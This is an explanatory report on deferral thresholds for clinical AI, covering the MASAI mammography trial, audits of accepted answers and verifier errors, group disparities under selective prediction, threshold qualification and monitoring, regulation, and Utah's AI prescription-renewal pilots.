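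Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so a rise in detection can exaggerate the benefit. Such cancers are unlikely to explain the rise here, according to the same position paper, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

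The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If every mammogram in the comparison group was read twice, those in the AI group were read about 1.12 times on average, so roughly one in eight had a second reader. The 44% is a measurement of reviewers' actual workload, which simulations can only estimate.

The trial also measured how radiologists behave when they work with AI. If they had become careless with mammograms that the software rated as low risk, more interval cancers would have appeared in the AI group. An offline estimate can't detect that kind of harm. But Gommers and colleagues could not separate the effect of the triage from the effect of marking suspicious areas, because the AI group had both.

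A fixed risk score and a deferral rule can also send the same case to different places. The table shows this for three invented mammograms.

| Model's probability of cancer | Triage by risk score | Deferral by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One radiologist | Accept "no cancer" |
| 50% | Two radiologists | Defer to a radiologist |
| 99% | Two radiologists | Accept "cancer" |

Triage by risk score gives the most attention to the patients most likely to be ill, even when the model is almost certain about them, whereas deferral by confidence sends clinicians the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. A learned rule such as CoDoC also uses clinicians' past accuracy, so it might let the model decide a case it scored at 50% if radiologists had done worse than the model on similar cases. MASAI's triage used fixed score levels and did not depend on how well radiologists read particular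 kinds of mammogram.

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and the software decided only whether a second radiologist would too, so its coverage, the share of cases in which the model's answer is accepted without a clinician, was zero. The trial's good results therefore don't show that a hospital can safely accept a model's "no cancer" without a radiologist reading the mammogram. Testing that could require even more women than MASAI's 106,000, because interval cancers were so rare that even with that many women, the confidence interval almost reached the non-inferiority limit.

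Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, uses an AI risk score to decide who should have a further test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the trial offered places to women whose mammograms had looked normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. This is similar to using a model's output to decide when to collect more information before anyone makes a decision. The researchers will judge the approach by how many women have advanced breast cancer within 27 months.

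## Auditing the answers that the rule accepted

Clinicians who review deferred cases see many of the model's mistakes, but none of those in the answers that the rule accepted. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, reviewers find 79 errors in the 300 deferred cases. The other 21 errors are among the 700 accepted answers, which nobody reads. If the confidence signal deteriorated and the rule accepted 60 of the 100 errors, the reviewers would find only 40, and the model would seem to have improved.

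Hospitals discover some false acceptances later, for instance when a patient returns with a disease that the model had ruled out, but they may never discover others, such as those that lead to unnecessary prescriptions. To estimate the selective risk of a system in use, a hospital therefore has to check a sample of the accepted answers.

### How to run an audit

Before reviewers look at the answers, the hospital should write down what counts as an error. An answer can contradict the patient's record or a guideline, or leave out something important, and reviewers who apply different standards will report different error rates. Reviewers should also grade the severity of each error, for example by whether it would have changed the patient's treatment, because in a simple count ten wrong dates outweigh one missed heart attack.

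The hospital then draws a random sample of accepted answers to estimate the overall error rate. It can add cases from strata (subsets of the accepted answers) where errors are more likely or more harmful, such as "normal" results, answers just above the threshold, answers for small patient groups and answers that conflict with a second model's output. The hospital can combine results from the strata only if every accepted answer had a known chance of selection. The binomial bounds used to set a threshold also give the sample size.

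Reviewers should not know that the rule accepted an answer, because acceptance suggests that the answer is right. The hospital should hide the verdict and mix some deferred cases into the batch, because reviewers could infer the verdict if they knew that every case had been accepted. When the answer is a diagnosis, reviewers can also record their own before they see the model's.

Two people should judge each answer independently, and a third should settle any disagreement. Philipp and colleagues used this design for 18,000 of their exam-style answers. After two ratings, 2,770 answers (15%) had no majority because the physicians disagreed or abstained. One more physician settled 92% of these, so the third opinion added little work. An audit should report the answers that remain unsettled instead of counting them as right.

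Finally, the hospital weights each stratum by its share of all accepted answers and reports an interval around the result. If several answers come from the same patient, the interval has to allow for that.

### Claims about cardiology guidelines

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) audited both the claims that a verifier rejected and a sample of those it accepted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, split each answer into individual claims, compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, in up to three rounds. The researchers ran each of four retrieval methods three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

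On its first pass, the verifier flagged 606 claims as refuted. The researchers checked all of them by hand.

| Result of the manual check | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| True hallucination: contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| Verifier error: agrees with the guideline | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the 606 flagged claims were hallucinations, so counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number. The 606 flags are not independent, because the verifier often flagged the same claim in several runs or with several retrieval methods. They cover 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were hallucinations.

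The hallucination count may be somewhat too low. A practising internist checked the 62 distinct claims the researchers had proposed as hallucinations and rejected three, but the paper describes no similar check of the supposed verifier errors. When GPT-5.4 judged the flagged claims again, it agreed with the verifier on 113 of those 235.

### The blind review of accepted claims

To estimate how many wrong claims had passed, Masimov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to recheck 300 claims that the verifier had marked as supported. GPT-5.4 agreed with the verifier on 289 and rejected 11. The internist then reviewed all 11 rejected claims and a random sample of 89 from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

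| Second judge | Claims in sample | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% | 6.5 |
| Disagreed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% | 3.0 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 5 | 3.2% (weighted) | 9.5 |

Five of the 100 reviewed claims were wrong, but 5% is too high an estimate. Disputed claims make up 11% of the reviewed claims and only 3.7% of the 300. The weighted estimate corrects for this:

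error rate = Σ *W*ₛ × *x*ₛ/*n*ₛ,

where *W*ₛ is the share of accepted answers in stratum *s*, *n*ₛ is the number reviewed and *x*ₛ is the number found wrong. Here it is (289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11), or 3.2%. Put another way, each of the 89 claims counts as about 3.2 claims, itself included, while each disputed claim counts as one. The paper states that simple pooling would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but 5% is only about 1.6 times 3.2%.

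The researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling the reviewed claims, which gave an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. The upper limit is probably too low, because resampling works badly with only five errors. The models agreed on 96% of the claims, and the researchers' separate interval for those claims alone reaches 7.8%. Combining the separate intervals for the two strata gives a range of about 1.4% to 8.6%. Two of the five errors were the same mistake in different answers, a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

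Weighting also lowers the estimated share of errors that the second judge caught. It rejected three of the five wrong claims, but these represent only about a third of the estimated 9.5 errors in the sample. About two thirds of the errors would therefore get through even if both models were used, although the researchers suggest that using both could catch most of the remaining errors. Sending disputed claims to a clinician would still be an efficient use of time, since more than one in four was wrong.

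The second judge was the same model that had written the answers, and Philipp and colleagues found that models tend to favour their own answers. This doesn't bias the 3.2% estimate, because the internist also reviewed a random sample of the claims that the judge had approved. A poor judge only makes the strata less useful, which widens the interval.

A more serious gap is that the 3.2% was measured only on claims marked as supported, although unverifiable claims also passed. In questions about individual patients, the system automatically marked every claim about the patient as unverifiable, so these claims reached the final answer without any check.

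### Errors left in the final answers

Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. This figure includes only errors in claims that the verifier still flagged at the end. If 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, another 452 errors would have gone unflagged. They would affect about one answer in five if they were spread at random. Across the published interval for the 3.2% error rate, the share of affected answers would range from 5% to 39%.

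The researchers conclude that the system reduced hallucinated content about tenfold. With the unflagged errors included, the total fell by about a third, from about 736 (284 flagged and 452 accepted) to about 501 (49 still flagged and the same 452). Over the same interval, the reduction could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. These figures are rough, partly because flagged claims counted as errors only if they contradicted the guideline, whereas the internist judged accepted claims for clinical correctness.

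Detection also varied widely between runs. A single run flagged between 36% and 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, depending on the retrieval method. Three runs together flagged between 71% and 80%, but only about one in eight of those were flagged in all three. The researchers recommend running the system three times when catching errors matters, at a cost of a few cents per question.

Some of this variation may come from the answers rather than the verifier. Each run appears to have started with a new answer from GPT-5.4, and a verifier can't flag an error that the new answer doesn't contain. Checking one fixed answer three times might therefore catch fewer additional errors than these runs did. The 59 hallucinations also exclude any that no run flagged, so the true detection rates are lower.

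Correction introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers. Often, the verifier had flagged a correct claim, and GPT-5.4 introduced the error when it rewrote the claim in response. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had flagged wrongly, 15 were wrong after rewriting. Between 85% and 95% of the correction loops ended with no claims flagged, but this does not show that the final answers were correct. A hospital that uses such a loop should therefore audit the final text and treat rewritten claims as a separate stratum.

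### What one reviewer can establish

The internist, one of the paper's authors, was the only clinician to judge the claims. One reviewer is enough for some errors because anyone can check them against the guideline. It gives 170 beats per minute, not 175, and grades a recommendation as Class IIa, not the stronger Class I. The review therefore establishes that wrong claims pass the verifier.

The internist's review is much weaker evidence of how many claims are wrong, because at such a low error rate even a few mistakes by the reviewer change the estimate considerably. If the internist overlooked a third of the wrong claims, the true error rate would be 4.7%. If the internist instead faulted 1% of the correct claims, it would be 2.2%. The published interval accounts only for sampling error, not for either kind of reviewer error.

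Physicians differ on such judgements. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers when neither abstained, and chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.61. Reviewers should disagree less about claims they can look up in a guideline than those physicians did about exam answers, for which they had only a short reference answer. Having a second reviewer check even some of the 100 claims would have shown how much the 3.2% depended on one person's judgement.

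Severity may be harder to agree on than correctness. Like difficulty, it is a matter of degree, and the same physicians agreed far less about how difficult a question was (0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Masimov and colleagues avoided the problem by sorting errors by type, such as a wrong number or a wrong grade of recommendation. They describe all five errors among the accepted claims as slightly misplaced boundaries. But one of these errors extended advice about low-risk exercise to people with gene variants that the guideline does not include, which could do more harm than a threshold that is off by five beats.

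### Coverage, risk and missed disease in each group

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a high rate among some patients. The audit should therefore report coverage, selective risk and missed disease for each patient group and each condition. Missed disease is the share of patients with the condition for whom the rule accepted an answer of "no disease".

An audit should report the share of ill patients missed in each group, because coverage and selective risk can be identical in groups where that share differs widely. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and the rule accepts 700 answers in each group, 21 of them wrong. In the first group, 16 of the errors are false alarms and five are missed illnesses; in the second, one is a false alarm and 20 are missed illnesses. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 3% in both, but the system misses 5% of the ill patients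 in the first group and 20% in the second.

A random sample is usually too small to show this. If a group makes up 4% of patients, a sample of 300 answers will include about 12 from that group. Even with no errors among the 12, the group's error rate could be as high as 22%. The hospital therefore needs to sample extra cases from small groups, then give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

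A stricter threshold can widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. In each dataset, a model could do well on average by relying on a cue that usually went with the right answer but failed for some groups. As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, it rose slowly on one dataset, went up and down on three and fell steadily on one.

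The chest X-rays were one of the three datasets with mixed results. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device. Jones and colleagues point out that this group is the most important clinically, because it includes patients whom nobody has diagnosed or treated. Everyone in the group has the disease, so the model's accuracy there is also its sensitivity.

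We can see why the gap widens by giving each answer a signed confidence, which is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The rule accepts an answer when the absolute value of this number reaches the threshold. In an invented example, the signed confidence follows a bell curve in each of three groups. The curves have the same width but different centres, and the threshold is one standard deviation from zero.

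| Accuracy with every answer accepted | Coverage at the threshold | Accuracy among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The best group gains 12 percentage points and the middle group only 8, so the gap between them grows. In the worst group, most of the curve is on the negative side, so raising the threshold removes right answers faster than wrong ones and accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric curves.

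They also devised a comparison that a hospital could use in its own audit. It accepts as many right and wrong answers as the real rule does, but picks them at random from all of the model's right and wrong answers, regardless of group. The real rules did worse than this random selection for the worst group. If a group accounts for 10% of all the model's errors, random selection would give it about 10% of the false acceptances. A share of 40% would mean that the model is unusually confident when it is wrong about these patients.

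Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy across groups, a stricter threshold improved accuracy in every group. This training requires knowing each patient's group, and a hospital may not have recorded the feature that defines the relevant groups, such as whether an X-ray shows a chest tube.

### Errors that calibration hides

Newer medical evidence concerns conditions instead of patient groups. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict which of 25 conditions a patient in intensive care has. Their main model, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. Its average calibration error was 2.1 percentage points over all patients, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition in question and 8.9 points among those who did not.

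This measure is bound to be high for rare conditions. If 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 5%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but for the patients who have the condition, its 5% is 95 points below the correct answer of 100%. The large error that the researchers describe as severe miscalibration may therefore mean that the model can't recognise the condition, rather than that its probabilities are wrong.

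The results for one group of conditions, "other upper respiratory disease", fit this explanation. MedFuse's calibration error was 0.7 points overall, 92.1 among patients with the disease and 5.5 among the rest. A model would get these figures if it gave patients with the disease an average probability of about 8% and everyone else about 5.5%. This is still dangerous with a deferral rule, because the rule would accept 8% as a confident "no" and nobody would review the patients who were ill.

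Lechuga López and colleagues also found that abstaining often lowered the models' measured performance. MedFuse's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without it, was 0.739 over all patients but averaged 0.705 across levels of coverage. This drop doesn't prove that selective risk rose. Deferring uncertain patients may leave few with the condition among those accepted, and the AUROC can then fall even if the error rate also falls.

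Overall calibration was a poor guide to which version of the model to use. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC among accepted patients from 0.705 to 0.764, but also more than doubled the overall calibration error, to 4.9 points. The improvement varied between conditions and was rarely statistically significant for a single condition. Temperature scaling left the AUROC at 0.705, as expected with only two possible answers.

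### Cases on either side of the threshold

An audit of accepted answers measures the errors that remain among them, but it doesn't show what the system gains by deferring the other cases. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) analyze deferral as if it were a medical treatment and ask how much it changes accuracy. For each deferred case, the effect is the difference between the accuracy of the person's decision and the accuracy of the answer the model would have given.

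If the hospital stores the model's answers to deferred cases, it can directly calculate how much deferral changed accuracy once it knows the right answers. In the invented example, the model was right on 221 of the 300 deferred cases. If clinicians were right on 270, deferral raised accuracy on those cases by 49/300, or 16.3 percentage points. Over all 1,000 cases, the gain is 4.9 points, which is the gain on deferred cases multiplied by the share deferred. Reporting only the overall gain makes deferral look less useful in a system that defers few cases.

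On a set of chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferring 20% of cases to people raised accuracy on those cases by 21 points. The gain was 26 points for men, but it was smaller for women and could have been zero. The researchers conclude that deferral helped men but not women. However, they don't report a test of the difference between the two gains, which may be due to chance. On photographs of galaxies, where the model was generally better than the people, deferring more than 30% of cases reduced accuracy.

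An auditor sometimes lacks the model's answers to deferred cases, for example because the system never runs the model on them or its owner won't release the answers. In that situation, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just above and just below the threshold. This is a regression discontinuity design, which Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021) describe in *Regression Discontinuity Designs* as one of the most widely used ways to estimate causal effects without an experiment.

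Suppose a rule accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.80. Cases at 0.801 and 0.799 are probably about equally difficult, but the model decides the first and a clinician decides the second. The method fits one line to accuracy against confidence among accepted cases and another among deferred cases, giving more weight to cases near the threshold. If the lines estimate accuracy at 0.80 as 88% for the model and 93% for clinicians, deferral adds five percentage points at the threshold.

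The sign of the effect also shows which way to move the threshold if accuracy is all that matters. A positive effect means clinicians would do better than the model on the least confident cases it now keeps, so the system should defer more cases, and a negative effect means it should defer fewer. On artificial data, Palomba and colleagues found an effect of −36 points when the model kept 20% of cases and +49 points when it kept 60%. They found no clear effect at 40% and 50%, where combined accuracy was highest.

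Most of the effects on real data were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because the method uses only cases near the threshold. Even a simple comparison needs about 530 cases on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 88% and 93%, and fitting lines takes more. The method also needs the right answers for accepted cases. A hospital normally lacks these, but could get them by auditing extra cases from just above the threshold.

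The comparison depends on the assumption that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. Palomba and colleagues note that this assumption may fail if clinicians put extra effort into cases they know the model has deferred. It would also fail if deferred patients automatically got another scan, because the estimate would then include the benefit of the scan. A hospital can look for jumps at the threshold in things that deferral can't affect, such as the patients' ages. A jump would be a warning, but finding none doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

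Even when the assumption holds, the result applies only at the threshold. It can't show whether clinicians would do better on cases accepted at 99% confidence, which may include some of the most harmful errors, such as missed fluid around the lungs in a patient without a chest tube. The random audit sample covers these cases. If reviewers answer each case before they see the model's answer, and the hospital later establishes the truth, the hospital can estimate how much accuracy would change if clinicians decided the accepted cases too. The estimate could be too favourable to clinicians, because reviewers may take more time over a case than clinicians on a ward.

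## Reviewing and changing a rule in clinical service

An audit estimates how often a rule's accepted answers are wrong, but somebody has to decide whether that error rate justifies starting the service, continuing it or changing the rule. A hospital should agree its standards before the service starts, because once staff rely on the system, any stricter standard will mean extra work for them.

### The written record

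The review starts with a short document that anyone can check the service against. The table gives invented entries for the hospital that chose a threshold of 0.90 to keep errors below 5%.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Audit questions about adult inpatients; no children and no treatment decisions |
| Tolerated errors | At most 5% of accepted answers wrong and at most 2% of ill patients missed |
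| Rule | Accept at a confidence of 0.90 or more, with named versions of the generator, prompt and verifier |
| Data | 1,000 calibration cases and a separate final check, with their dates and clinics |
| Fallback | Clinicians answer every case, urgent ones first |
| Authority to stop | A named consultant and a deputy |

The fallback plan needs a realistic estimate of staff time. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day and defers 20% of them to clinicians, who spend four minutes on each. Those reviews take about 13 hours a day in total. If the rule is switched off and clinicians review every case, they need about 67 hours. A hospital that can't find those hours will be reluctant to stop a failing system, so the record should state which cases can wait and for how long.

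### Qualifying a threshold with READY

Before a rule runs on current patients, the hospital can test it on past cases. READY, the procedure that Chatrath and colleagues applied to clinical audit, tests the model and its reviewers as one system. Their combined accuracy is

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is coverage, *a* is accuracy among accepted answers and *h* is the reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases.

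The researchers randomly split 750 cases into two halves. On the first half, they looked for the cheapest threshold that put combined accuracy at least five percentage points above the target. They then tested that threshold unchanged on the second half. A system qualified only if the lower confidence bound on its combined accuracy reached the target.

The five-point margin allows for chance. With 375 cases, an ordinary 95% binomial lower bound reaches 76% only if about 300 answers, or 80%, are right. If a system fails, its team needs fresh cases for another attempt.

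READY's case study covered 16 AI systems on a benchmark of retrospective audits and did not send the deferred cases to reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases to qualify at 76%. If reviewers were right on only 75% of those cases, combined accuracy would fall by 5.9 points, more than the whole margin. The assumption also made any target above 90% impossible to meet. The researchers recommend reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a system would still qualify, which a hospital could compare with its own staff's performance.

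A system can also qualify while many of its accepted answers are wrong. If GPT-5.4 and its reviewers together reached 81%, the target plus the margin, only about 75% of the model's accepted verdicts would be right. READY allows a separate limit on serious errors, but the rule used to choose thresholds in the case study did not include one. A hospital should add a limit on selective risk.

Some systems also offer few useful thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values across all the cases, compared with 36 for GPT-5.4-mini. With so few values, a small change in the threshold either has no effect or changes whether a large block of answers is accepted.

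### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the system runs on current cases and stores its answers where clinicians can't see them, while clinicians decide every case as usual. The trial shows how many cases the rule would defer, whether the records arrive complete and on time, and how often the accepted answers would have been wrong. Clinicians make mistakes too, so independent reviewers should establish the right answer for at least a sample of cases.

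A silent trial can't show how clinicians will react to deferrals. In the survey of 259 clinicians, deferrals may have caused missed treatments, so the hospital needs to release the system in stages. At first, a clinician checks every accepted answer before anyone uses it. If the results are good enough, clinicians can check answers soon after use, and later check only a random sample.

Reviewers should record what evidence allows each change of stage. High agreement between clinicians and the system in the first stage may be partly due to automation bias, so some clinicians should give their own answer before they see the system's.

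### Monitoring and the stopping rule

The hospital can check the deferral rate, the spread of confidence values and the number of missing answers every day for warning signs, because none of these measures needs labels. At 1,000 cases a day and a true deferral rate of 20%, chance alone will rarely take the number of deferrals outside 160 to 240. A day with 350 deferrals means something has changed, but something can also change while the rate stays steady.

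The hospital has to estimate the error rate from the audit sample, and its stopping rule should state how many errors are too many. Suppose it audits 200 accepted answers a month and tolerates a 5% error rate. If it waits for strong evidence that the rate is above 5%, it will stop only after finding 16 or more errors. But a true rate of 8% would produce fewer than 16 errors in nearly half of months. The hospital needed evidence that the rate was below 5% to start the service. If it then needs strong evidence that the rate is above 5% to stop, a bad rule could run for months.

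A lower trigger for a pause avoids this but causes some false alarms. One severe error, such as a missed heart attack, may justify a pause even if the error count is below the trigger. The person named in the record should be able to stop the rule without permission from the supplier or from the manager whose budget depends on it.

### Changes that require revalidation

The evidence for a rule applies to one combination of model, prompt, verifier, threshold, patients and reviewers. If any of these changes, some of the evaluation has to be repeated.

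| Change | What may differ afterwards | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Generator version | Error rate, kinds of error, confidence | Run the test cases again and choose a new threshold |
| Prompt | Answers and stated confidence | Run the test cases again and choose a new threshold |
| Verifier | Which errors it catches | Score the saved answers again and choose a new threshold |
| Threshold | Coverage and selective risk | Check the new threshold on fresh cases |
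| Patient mix | How reliable each answer is | Collect and label new cases |
| Review staff | Accuracy and speed on deferred cases | Measure the new reviewers and recalculate combined accuracy |

The table broadly follows READY's rules. Chatrath and colleagues require a new run after a material change to the agent, its tools or the population of cases. If only the assumed quality or cost of human review changes, they recalculate from the saved results. Saved answers are also enough to compare thresholds, because moving the threshold doesn't change the model's answers.

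A hospital's system can also change without any action by the hospital. If it uses a commercial model over the internet, the provider may update the model and keep the same name. In the earlier example, a model was wrong on 10% of cases, and a verifier that caught half of its errors lowered selective risk to 5.5%. If an update reduces the model's error rate to 8% but makes its errors harder to spot, the verifier might still accept 95% of right answers but catch only a fifth of the wrong ones. Coverage would then rise from 90.5% to 93.8%, leaving reviewers with fewer cases, but selective risk would rise to 6.8% even though the model is more accurate.

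The hospital can ask the provider for a fixed version and notice of any change, and it can store the version identifier with every answer. It should also run the same reference cases regularly and compare the answers and confidence values with earlier ones, in case the model changes but the identifier doesn't. Many models give varying results from run to run, so the hospital first has to measure the normal variation. If a difference exceeds that, the hospital should send every case to clinicians until it has tested the new version.

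### Pressure to defer less

At 1,000 cases a day, a rise in the deferral rate from 20% to 35% adds 150 daily reviews, which take 10 hours at 4 minutes each. Without the extra hours, reviewers have to cut their time per case from 4 minutes to 2.3, or a backlog builds up.

Lowering the threshold until the deferral rate returns to 20% would reduce staff workload the same day, but it would also accept 150 answers a day that the rule now defers. If 15% of those are wrong, and 3% of the other 650 accepted answers are wrong, selective risk is 5.25%, which is over the hospital's limit. Staff would notice the time saved immediately but would not see most of the additional errors.

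For this reason, a lower threshold should get the same review as a new rule. As part of that review, the hospital also has to find out why deferrals rose. The patients may be sicker, a data feed may have failed or the provider may have updated the model, and in each case the old evidence may no longer apply. Until the review is complete, the hospital can bring in more reviewers, postpone cases that can wait or stop using the system for some kinds of case. It can let the named person raise the threshold immediately, since raising it by mistake usually causes delay, but it should not let one person lower it.

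### What the law requires and what regulators advise

In the United States, federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not rely primarily on them. A system whose accepted answers are used without a professional's review would have difficulty meeting that condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the law in its guidance on clinical decision support, but this guidance does not bind manufacturers.

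The law also allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan for a device. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make the future changes described there without a new application. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe each change, its risks and how the manufacturer will test it. A plan could cover a new threshold or generator version, but the manufacturer can't test an update that its supplier makes without notice.

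The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers must build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee and stop the system, and monitor it in use. Hospitals must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028.

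Since June 2025, Great Britain's medical device regulations have included more detailed duties on monitoring devices after sale. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and its American and Canadian counterparts have also jointly published principles for change control plans, but the principles are advisory.

None of these laws or guidance documents sets a deferral threshold, a maximum selective risk or a minimum share of cases for clinicians to review. A hospital or manufacturer has to choose and justify those figures.

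### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's agreement for a live AI prescription-renewal service includes staged physician review. In the pilot, which the state launched in January 2026, the telehealth company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A state can't waive federal law, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

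The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules for an AI that renews prescriptions. The AI confirms the patient's identity and prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or refers the request to a physician. It must refer requests with conflicting information, signs of a problem with the medicine or complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", for which the agreement gives no values. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The AI may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

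Physician review becomes lighter in three phases. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a similar plan at Nolla Health, which began offering AI prescriptions for acne in Utah in October 2026.

| Physician review | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
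| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

By the rule of three, 250 patients without an error would put the error rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. But Doctronic's original list had 192 medicines and combinations, so 250 patients would average only 1.3 for each. The state later tightened this rule. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

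The final phase provides much less information. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would contain only 50, so the state would have to combine several months of samples to detect a modest decline.

The agreement requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and, separately, with its denials, so that a high rate for one can't hide a low rate for the other. It also requires Doctronic to log every decision point. It lists measures for each phase, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree, but sets no pass marks for them. The office says in its published answers that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before review becomes lighter, that a tool that misses a benchmark doesn't advance, and that companies gain nothing by escalating fewer cases. Either side can end the agreement at any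 time.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. The percentages imply these counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Pass to a physician | 193 | 87 | 280 |

If the AI had issued its renewals without review, coverage would have been 72%, and a physician would have objected to 9% of the renewals. The physicians who objected wanted more information, such as laboratory results, so an objection doesn't always mean an error. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the risk in the disagreements reported by then as minor to moderate at most. It recorded no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities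 to deliberate misuse.

The 91% agreement has limits. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask. They also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the AI's mistakes could be more serious than a colleague's. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

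Doctronic's proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study was a poor basis for predicting how the AI would handle renewals, because it tested a different task and measured agreement differently.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good reason to continue the first phase, but not to move to the second, when patients may receive a medicine before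 a physician has looked at the request.

The state has since removed butalbital and flecainide from the list and now consults a working group of the board about new proposals. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. August AI, another company with a renewal pilot, will start with lower-risk medicines and needs written approval before it can reduce human review, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

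The Doctronic agreement is less clear about changes to the AI itself. Changes to the proposal need written approval from the office's director. But the proposal also provides for regular updates to safety parameters and for training on feedback from clinical outcomes, without linking either to a return to full physician review. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that suppliers may be able to make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than at the start.

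The agreement's 12-month term ran to October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision from the office.
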